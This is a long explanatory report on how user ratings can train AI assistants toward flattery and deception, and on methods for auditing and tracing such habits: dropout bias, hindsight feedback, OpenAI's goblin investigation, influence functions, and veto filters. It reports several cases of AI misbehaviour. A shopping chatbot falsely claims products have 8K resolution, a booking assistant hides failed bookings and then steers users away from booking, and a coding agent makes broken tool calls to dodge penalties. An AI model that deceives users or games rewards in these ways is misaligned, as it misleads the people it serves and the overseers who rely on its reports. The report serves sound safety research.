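### When people drop out

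Dropout can produce the same result without anyone changing. Suppose the exposed group starts with 500 people who like flattery, at +30 points, and 500 who dislike it, at −50. Their average is −10. If 50 of the first kind and 350 of the second leave, the average among those who remain is:

(450 × 30 + 150 × (−50)) / 600 = +10

That is an extreme case, but smaller losses can also change the average. If only 100 people left and all of them disliked flattery, the average would rise from −10 to about −5.6.

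Calculating changes only for people who completed both tests solves the problem in this example, because none of their preferences changed. But if exposure makes some people like flattery more and others hate it, and those who hate it leave, the results will show only the shift towards flattery. The company can reduce this bias by paying people to take the final test even if they have stopped using the assistant.

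Ibrahim and colleagues report that 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not finish all twelve sessions of their trial, while 10% of those without one did not complete both surveys. Dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three chatbots, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. For example, a flattering chatbot could lose people who dislike praise while a challenging one lost as many who dislike criticism. The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and used a statistical method that allows for missing answers, but the method assumes that the data they collected can account for who went missing.

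Product statistics often average only over active users, so they can hide dropout entirely. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. Clicks per active user rose in the first week and then settled close to their original level, so the change looked harmless. But the advertisements drove users away, and the expected total of future clicks fell. An assistant's average approval could likewise hold steady or rise because its critics had left.

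### Rating advice after the consequences

A user who rates advice within a minute has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that guess. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if people learn the outcome before they give feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the table of features, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask. A larger model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared the chatbot's service with another chatbot's. The researchers scored the purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying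 $500 when a $400 product would have been enough scored 0.8.

When the simulated customer gave feedback immediately, training raised satisfaction while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. In the hindsight version, the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement before giving feedback, and training improved both measures. Training no longer rewarded false claims, because the simulated outcome depended on the product's real features, not on what the chatbot had said about them.

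This chatbot had the information it needed to answer honestly, unlike the model in the reading test by Wen and colleagues. The product table left some features unspecified, but the chatbot could have said so.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each chatbot, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

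| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly identical immediate ratings but clearly different later ones. A company that saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

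Shopping is a favourable case, however, because the requirement was explicit and the outcome was clear and immediate. Participants also read answers that the chatbots had written in advance. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who rejected a suitable product because of a false answer would never have found out. Advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad, and even then the user can't know how the alternative would have gone.

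Some evidence from real use suggests that waiting changes ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings after acting on an answer, especially their ratings of its accuracy and relevance. A company could ask a sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked, though it would again have to consider which users reply.

Users can correct false expectations by looking back, but this doesn't undo changes in the users themselves. Bob, who converts to conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example, would approve of his conversion afterwards. False beliefs can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and some had gone on to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. An audit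 that used later ratings from such users would also need to check the facts independently.

### Learning or being shaped?

Even if the 18-point effect in the worked example were real, it would not prove that anything had gone wrong, because experience is supposed to change people's preferences. A programmer may start to prefer answers that include tests after several untested ones have failed. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a Google paper on advertisements, found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before. The product had changed their behaviour, but they were also responding sensibly to evidence.

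Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider a person disempowered if his beliefs have become less accurate, his value judgements less his own, or his actions less consistent with his values. They do not count a change in behaviour, a lost skill or deference to an assistant as harmful in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by their definition.

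An audit can test part of this by including answers whose accuracy the auditors already know. Suppose people choose between a warm answer and a plain one. Exactly one is correct, and it is the warm one half the time. The table shows how often people might choose the warm answer.

| Correct answer | Control group | Exposed group that has learned | Exposed group that has been shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
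| The warm one | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| The plain one | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The preference for warm answers has risen by ten points in both exposed groups. But the group that has learned picks the correct answer 80% of the time, up from 60%, while the shaped group picks it only 55% of the time. An audit that recorded only the average preference for warm answers could not distinguish the two groups.

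Many preferences are neither right nor wrong. If users come to enjoy a chatty style, for example, an auditor can show them how their ratings have changed and ask whether they are happy about it. It also helps to ask whether they sought the change, as a user does when asking an assistant to teach them to appreciate poetry. Neither question is conclusive, because the change itself may have affected how users answer.

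### Privacy and consent

Such audits need long conversation histories, which are sensitive because they can reveal when someone was ill or lonely. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow a user from one to the next. They also had to use rated conversations to study trends over time, because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for a shorter period.

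As a compromise, the company could calculate a rough exposure category when the user rates an answer, such as "100 to 499 conversations, mostly with warm versions", and then remove the link to the account. An auditor could compare ratings across categories but could not follow individuals. Following individuals would require a panel of volunteers who agree to let the company link their ratings under a study number. Volunteers may not be typical users, and those who later delete their data would cause the same problems as any other dropout.

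Assigning people to months of flattery could also harm them. Kirk and colleagues had ethical approval and informed consent, gave participants a button to report harm, and explained the research to them at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. Ibrahim and colleagues also had approval and consent, but they deliberately chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Trials on harmless topics are easier to justify but less informative about the most worrying cases.

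A company whose normal product already flatters people can reduce the risk by giving a random group a less flattering version, because nobody then receives more flattery than they would have otherwise. But this design measures the effect of reducing flattery, and a preference that took a year to form may not fade in three months. If the two groups still gave the same ratings at the end, the company could not conclude that its earlier models had not shaped users' preferences.

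## How can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the feedback that caused it?

Comparing users with different histories can show whether earlier models changed what people reward. A company may also need to start with a strange habit in a new model and look for the data or reward that caused it. The clearest public example is OpenAI's search for the cause of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which the company described in April 2026.

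### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, because a single "goblin" in a metaphor does no harm and the habit had not lowered any test score.

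GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, so the company looked at where the mentions came from. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

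A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain part of that gap without any fault in training. To check the training itself, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because answers to a question about a fantasy game may both mention goblins and score highly for playfulness, even if the word itself doesn't affect the score. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

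The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was. OpenAI also didn't give the number of datasets. It could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the first would be much weaker evidence.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. If the rate under the Nerdy prompt doubled from 2% to 4%, for example, the rate elsewhere might have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%. The company concluded that the style had transferred from one setting to the other.

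Reusing the model's answers as training data could then strengthen the habit. Some high-reward answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. When developers used such answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learned the habit by imitating them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

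OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and use of the words rose again in that model, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning the creatures. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI explained itself because people outside the company noticed this instruction.

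The explanation is convincing, though OpenAI did not publish the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward. It removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, and it gives no results from a model trained after both changes. Something else in training could have raised the use of creature words in both settings.

A habit can spread far during training when nothing penalises it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained models against a reward model alone. In a clinical counselling task, the average number of suspect patterns per reply almost tripled during training. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum where the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Most reward models score only the final answer, so a habit can also grow in the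 reasoning.

OpenAI designed the faulty goblin reward without using users' clicks, and users' main contribution was to complain. An auditor who examined only thumbs ratings would have found nothing wrong with them. The fault was also easier to trace than one caused by clicks, because OpenAI had a separate reward for the Nerdy style and could check that reward separately. If a reward model trained on a million ratings had favoured goblins, the same check would have identified the reward model but not the ratings responsible.

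### Estimating the effect of one rating

The obvious way to measure a rating's effect is to delete it, retrain the reward model and see what changes. For a million ratings, that would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models trained on pairs of answers:

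I(dᵢ) = −∇L(V)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(dᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dᵢ | One training example: a prompt, two answers and a label for the one the rater chose |
| ℓ(dᵢ) | The reward model's loss on that example |
| ∇ℓ(dᵢ) | The gradient of that loss, a list of how fast it changes as each of the model's parameters changes |
| V | The validation set, a small collection of comparisons that the auditor trusts |
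| ∇L(V)ᵀ | The gradient of the total loss on V, written as a row so that the product is a single number |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves; it converts an example's pull on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move |

The result, I(dᵢ), is the rate at which the validation loss would change if the example were given slightly more weight in training. A positive score means the example makes the reward model worse by the auditor's standard, and a negative score means it helps.

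Suppose a reward model had only one parameter. The validation gradient is −2, so increasing the parameter would reduce the validation loss. The training example has a gradient of 3, so training on it lowers the parameter. If the Hessian, H, is 4, the example's influence is −(−2) × ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Each example in a dataset of 15,000 has a weight of 1/15,000, so deleting this one would reduce the validation loss by about 1.5 / 15,000, or 0.0001. One rating rarely matters much, so auditors rank thousands of them by influence and examine the highest-ranked.

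The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Large neural networks don't meet this condition, so the scores are approximations even before anyone simplifies the calculation. It needs a lot of simplifying because the Hessian is so large. Min and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training only a small set of added weights, but these still came to 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have had 42 million rows and as many columns.

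They used an existing approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with products of pairs of gradients. Each gradient took up 160 megabytes, so storing 100,000 of them would have needed up to 16 terabytes. They therefore compressed each one to 256 kilobytes, roughly preserving the products. For 100,000 examples, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the earlier method.

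To test whether the scores could find biased feedback, the researchers altered labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. In one test, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. The validation sets contained comparisons in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery.

A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Chance would give 50%, and other methods that score each example reached about 60%. The influence scores also detected 5.3 percentage points more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did for length, and 14.8 points more for sycophancy, at the same rate of false alarms.

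Even so, a detector that scores about 71% might catch 60% of the sycophantic labels while wrongly flagging 30% of the others. Of the 15,000 comparisons, it would flag about 4,700, and only about 375 of those (8%) would have reversed labels. Flags at the top of the ranking should be more reliable than the rest, but a company that deleted everything above such a threshold would throw away mostly honest feedback.

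The most persuasive result comes from labels that nobody had tampered with. The researchers asked people to rejudge the 100 original comparisons with the worst scores on the test for length bias, along with 100 random ones. The reviewers found 47 mislabelled cases in the first group and 13 in the second. Reversing the labels of harmful examples and retraining the reward model also improved its accuracy on the validation sets.

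The method depends on the validation set, however. As few as 50 examples were enough, but when the researchers took them from a different dataset, performance on the length test fell from 80% to 62%. The validation set also defines what counts as bias, so two auditors could give the same thumbs-up opposite scores if one considers warmth a virtue and the other considers it flattery.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

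Influence functions help an auditor who already has a suspicion. Other methods look for what a dataset rewards without requiring the auditor to guess first. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turned preference data into written principles that a reader could inspect for bias. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that starts with the differences between the answers in each pair.

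A standard program converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four for any one pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only the descriptions that also fit new pairs.

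Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that a rater chooses an answer:

P(the rater chooses the first answer) = σ(α + β·z + γ·d)

Here z is how much more of the feature the first answer has than the second, and d is the difference in length. The method estimates α, β and γ from the data, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry loss. If β is positive, raters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, even when the two answers are equally long.

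A dataset can measure a preference for a trait only if the answers being compared differ in that trait. If every pair contains two equally flattering answers, an auditor can't tell from the ratings whether people like flattery, however many ratings there are. The auditor can check whether the answers differ before anyone rates them.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that people rewarded different things in each. Jokes made an answer more likely to win among Reddit users but less likely to win among the paid annotators in Anthropic's data. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare models, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The researchers confirmed that many of these refusals were proper responses to toxic requests, and that visitors had often voted for the unsafe answer instead. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, so they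 resemble users of a chat product more closely than paid annotators do.

A description of the feedback is only a starting point. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic in conversations where it is relevant.

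On average, the features captured about two thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. In a sample of annotators' explanations, 60% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers also reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest anti-refusal feature and retrained a reward model. Its score on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not change measurably. The method does not cover accuracy, though. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is true.

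Sometimes an unwanted behaviour comes from training data other than the feedback. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, give the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They argue that models learn accidental associations between the form of a prompt and a type of response, such as contradicting the user. They built one tool to find such failures and another, TURF, to trace them to patterns in the training data. On Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all its data, they traced failures in the finished model to the supervised fine-tuning examples. The associations learned from those examples had survived reinforcement learning, so an auditor who searched only the preference data would have missed the cause.

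### Searching the model's activations

As a language model reads text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. Some directions in these numbers correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues used a direction of this kind to make their chatbot friendlier. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, also use such directions to find training examples that would strengthen a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the scoring formula:

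score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

The vector v is the direction for the trait, a(x, y) is the model's activations on prompt x with the training answer y, and a(x, y′) is its activations with y′, the answer it would have written itself. Suppose the training answer measures 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 2. The score is the difference, 3, so training on the example should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also measures 5, the score is 0, because the training answer is no more sycophantic than what the model already writes.

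Kowal and colleagues show that this formula is a simplified influence function that replaces the validation loss with the trait and omits the Hessian. On 1,000 examples, it took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. At that rate, a million examples would take about 39 hours instead of 13 days, and the 13 days do not include estimating the Hessian.

The simplified scores are less reliable when harmful examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause. The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were faulty, such as bad medical advice or mathematical mistakes, and measured whether the models became "evil" or sycophantic in general. The simplified scores worked well for medical advice. They were worse than influence functions at linking mathematical mistakes to evil answers, and an even simpler version sometimes failed completely. A full influence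 function aimed at the trait gave the best results but required the full computation.

These datasets contained planted faults, as most tests of attribution do. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that real training data come with no list of the examples that caused a behaviour, so researchers add some known causes and check whether a method ranks them first. However, planted examples are often more uniform and easier to spot than a bias that thousands of users share.

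Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a fault that nobody had planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, tested OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Before DPO, the model refused requests to do things such as write false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also contained a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

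The researchers took prompts on which the two versions behaved differently and subtracted the activations for the earlier version's answer from those for the later one's. They averaged these differences to get what they call a probe, which pointed in the direction of the new behaviour. For each training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. If this difference pointed the same way as the probe, they suspected the pair of contributing to the behaviour. The top-ranked pairs were requests for crude or explicit material in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

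Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports on a method meant to be used before training begins. Examining a preference dataset through a model's internal concepts reportedly accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model later learned. The researchers expected one public dataset of some 260,000 pairs to increase sycophancy, but their general tests showed almost no change. The increase was confined to nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which the trained model answered with praise. Like the simulated chatbot that exploited only 2% of its users, this model could pass a broad test for sycophancy. The company also added mentions of goblins to some training answers until the model mentioned them in about half its responses, then found and removed the cause. Goodfire sells software based on this method, so independent tests would be valuable.

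The methods require different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others.

| Method | What an auditor needs | What researchers found | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers to the same task (OpenAI) | Answers from training, their scores and a suspect word | A reward that favoured creature words | They tracked the habit with and without the Nerdy prompt |
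| Influence functions (Min and colleagues) | The reward model, its data and a trusted validation set | Labels that favoured length or flattery | They planted errors, asked people to review real labels and retrained the reward model |
| Dataset description (Movva and colleagues) | The pairs of answers and the labels | Votes against proper refusals | They reversed labels and retrained the reward model |
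| Persona-vector scores (Kowal and colleagues) | The model's activations and a direction for the trait | Planted examples of bad advice and faulty work | They removed examples and retrained the model |
| Probe from two versions (Goodfire) | The model before and after training, and the pairs | Pairs that taught compliance with harmful requests | They removed or reversed pairs and retrained the model |

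### Removing the suspects and retraining

A high score suggests, but does not prove, that an example contributed to the behaviour. The strongest test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. A fair test compares the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, since training on less data can weaken a behaviour by itself.

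Goodfire used a probe to choose 30,000 of OLMo 2's 378,000 training pairs, removed them, and repeated the DPO training. Harmful answers to a separate set of 120 prompts fell by 63%, more than when a language model or a gradient-based method chose the pairs. The probe had no advantage when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, excluding the cost of building it, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives. Reversing the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics.

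Filtering the data by which model wrote each answer was cruder but worked even better. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out answers from the four most problematic models reduced harmful answers by 84%. This may have removed more data than the other tests did, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But it required only knowing which model wrote each answer, which is one of the simplest fields in a provenance record.

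The tests were possible because Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data and intermediate versions. Researchers could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official model. Only the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude could do this for those models.

Retraining can also show that an attribution was wrong. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 displayed after supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling people that their feelings were valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing a tenth of the data did not make the model validate feelings less.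 Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the use of bold either.

The methods had some use. The researchers also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| How they chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
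|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The activation method found fewer of the risky examples than influence functions did but reduced the bad behaviour about twice as much. Counting the planted examples a method catches is therefore an imperfect substitute for retraining, because some examples do more damage than others.

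Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of the seven habits at an earlier stage, as parts of a general assistant character. Almost any fine-tuning would then bring them out together. When they trained the model only on coding problems, all the habits appeared to some extent except refusal, which did not increase. They used 1% of the fine-tuning data and a form of training that needs less compute, so the full process might behave differently. They also studied example answers rather than preference data, which train a model to favour one of two answers.

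Refusal was the only habit they could clearly reduce by removing data. The best results from Movva and colleagues and from Goodfire's probe also involve refusals. The evidence is weaker for flattery. Min and colleagues could detect planted sycophantic labels only moderately well, and Goodfire could not fully remove the praise for nonsensical physics even after finding the data behind it. An auditor has a fair chance of finding the examples behind a habit if they form a small, similar group, but a mild preference for praise spread across millions of ratings may leave no such group to remove.

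### Why the user's history stays hidden

Suppose two people ask the same question, see the same two answers and choose the flattering one. Anna has always enjoyed praise. Ben used to dislike it but came to expect it after a year with a flattering assistant. If the company stores only the prompt, the answers and the choice, their records will be identical.

Any method that works from those records must treat the two examples alike. They have the same loss and gradient, so they have the same influence. Their embeddings and activations also match, because the text is the same. Movva and colleagues write the probability of a label as P(y | r_A, r_B, p), where y is the choice, r_A and r_B are the answers and p is the prompt. Nothing in this expression represents what the rater had used before. More computing power or a better approximation of the Hessian wouldn't help, because the records don't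 contain that information.

Knowing who gave each rating is not enough either. Community Alignment includes a code for each annotator, which let Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. The estimate doesn't show how these preferences arose.

If a model retrained without Anna's and Ben's ratings flatters less, those ratings contributed to the flattery. But retraining doesn't show what Ben would have chosen if he had used a different assistant, because it changes the data the model learns from, not the assistant Ben used.

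A company can learn more from attribution if it also has records of which assistant each rater was randomly assigned to use. Suppose one random group uses a flattering assistant and another uses a plain one, and each then supplies 100,000 ratings of the same pairs of answers. If an influence function flagged 6,000 ratings from the first group and 4,000 from the second, exposure to the flattering assistant would account for about 2,000 extra flagged ratings. The company still couldn't tell which of the 6,000 those were, because identical ratings of the same pair would get the same score whether or not exposure caused them.

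## Which filters and corrections work?

A company that suspects some of its ratings are contaminated has four main options, which differ in what happens to a thumbs-up for a flattering answer.

| Response | What the company does with the thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Deletes the rating, or the whole conversation, before training |
| Reweight it | Trains on it but counts it for less |
| Balance it | Trains on it alongside other rewards, such as helpfulness and safety |
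| Keep it as a warning sign | Doesn't train on it, but investigates when approval changes |

### Vetoes and safety data

Bad answers seem easiest to remove when they are obvious, as when a chatbot praises a plan to steal medication. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested four versions of a filter after their models had learned to exploit simulated users. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the conversations and could veto any it considered harmful, regardless of the user's rating.

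| Veto | How the judge decided | What happened to vetoed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A general instruction to identify harmful behaviour | The researchers discarded them |
| Constitution | A list of written principles | The researchers discarded them |
| Five-point | A harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2 | The researchers discarded them |
| Negative training | The same instruction as the normal veto | The model trained on them as examples of what to avoid |

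The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. The five-point scale and negative training each had advantages, but these were not additive when the two were combined.

For the booking assistant, the researchers showed the judge that the booking tool had failed, and told it that the user couldn't see this and that hiding an error was a form of deception. With the vetoes in place, the model no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the judge often missed.

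An invented example shows why. Users give 3 out of 10 to an honest report of the error, 6 to a reply that questions whether the trip is wise, and 9 to a false confirmation. Without a veto, training favours the false confirmation. If the judge vetoes every false confirmation but only a fifth of the doubting replies, the highest-rated conversations left in the data are mostly ones in which the model discouraged the trip. Honest reports still have the lowest rating, so removing the lies only shifts training towards the next highest-rated way to hide the error.

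The therapy conversations were easier to judge. The judge caught most of the open encouragement of harm, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the model's average output. The model still learned to encourage harmful habits consistently. Each round of training selected the highest-rated of the remaining conversations, so it probably favoured the most validating answers that could pass the filter, and the next round started from the resulting model.

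The other remedy was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic. Even at 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. But the models did better on the public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and some looked safer than they had before any of the training.

The most likely explanation is that the safety data and the user ratings trained the model in behaviors that didn't conflict. From general safety examples, a model learns to answer prompts like those in public tests. Few of these examples involve a lonely user with a gambling habit whose profile describes them as dependent on the chatbot. A model can therefore behave well on the safety examples and still flatter that user, and a company that relied on the public tests would conclude that the remedy had worked.

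### What a deleted example teaches

A deleted example earns neither a reward nor a penalty, so deletion can create an incentive. Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls because the company discarded them, so the agent avoided a penalty for failing. In the booking simulation, deletion removed the reward for lying but left the reward for steering. The two filters had opposite purposes, but both changed which behaviour earned the highest reward.

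Anyone who adds a filter should check which of the model's behaviors become more common afterwards. The number of vetoes is a poor measure, because it also falls when a model learns to do things the judge misses. For the booking assistant, a better measure is the share of users who find out that the booking failed. Lying and steering both lower that share, so a switch from one to the other wouldn't look like progress.

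Deleting training data also does not remove the cause of a habit. If OpenAI had filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data but kept the reward that favoured them, later training could have taught the model to use them again.

### Why lower weights are not enough

Reweighting can correct for people who give more feedback than others. But if feedback rewards harmful behaviour towards a few users, giving those users their fair share of influence doesn't remove the incentive for that behaviour.

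In the earlier example, giving harmful validation only to the 2% of users who preferred it raised the average rating by 0.014, even though every user already counted equally. If the company gave those users' ratings a tenth of the normal weight, the gain would shrink to about 0.0014 but remain positive. Because the model can treat each group differently, it can get better ratings from the small group without lowering its ratings from everyone else.

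A weaker incentive helps in practice because training also penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, and small gains are hard to learn from noisy ratings. Giving vulnerable users' ratings a weight of zero would remove the incentive altogether, but the company would first have to identify those users, and it would then have no ratings showing how the model treats them.

### Meta's filter and its safety reward

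At Meta, the heart reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely react warmly when an assistant refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to find and remove the training examples that penalized such refusals, but the bias hardly changed. They decided against heavy filtering, partly because it could introduce unexpected biases, and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

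One possible reason for the small effect is that deletion removes evidence against refusals without adding any in their favour. If refusals almost never receive hearts, the remaining data contain few refusals that users liked. A reward model that has learned to favour a warm tone would still score most refusals low. WildReward had more effect by correcting labels instead of deleting examples, but this worsened results on harmless requests.

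The separate safety reward gave only limited protection. Meta trained for helpfulness, safety and hearts as three tasks, each with its own prompts. The safety prompts were deliberate attempts to elicit harmful answers, while the heart prompts came from ordinary conversations. This setup can help the model keep refusing to assist with a crime, but it does much less to prevent a cheerful answer to someone with a bad business plan, because no safety prompt resembles that conversation. Even on the safety tests, violations rose slightly in both versions trained on hearts.

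### A weighted sum or a minimum standard

The researchers' untested alternative to Meta's weighted sum would reward hearts only when helpfulness is high, so the two methods can score different answers highest. In an invented example, a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious error in its costs, and the model writes three replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | Sum with approval at 0.1 | Sum with approval at 0.3 |
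|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, finds the error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Kind, finds the error | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering, misses the error | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The weights add up to one, so helpfulness counts for 0.9 in the first sum and 0.7 in the second. The blunt reply wins when the weight on approval is below about 0.27, and the flattering one wins when it is higher. The kind reply doesn't win at any weight, although many people would consider it the best of the three.

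A constraint can select the kind reply. Suppose approval counts only when a reply scores at least 0.7 for helpfulness. The flattering reply fails however much approval it gets, and the kind reply beats the blunt one on approval. With a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for missing the error.

Choosing the threshold is harder than it looks in the example. If it were 0.5, the flattering reply would qualify and win. Helpfulness scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model also have no fixed zero point, so a score of 0.7 can mean different levels of helpfulness for different prompts. A company could instead require each reply to score nearly as well as the current model's reply to the same prompt. It would also need a rule for prompts where no reply qualifies.

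The constraint also depends on an accurate helpfulness model. If the model overrated the flattering reply by 0.15, that reply would score 0.75, qualify, and win easily on approval. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors because replies that exploit them get high reward.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint aimed directly at sycophancy. When a user holds a false belief, the trained model may not agree with it more often than the starting model did. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a company can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

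λ = max{ 0, (1/k) · log(m₁ / m₀) }

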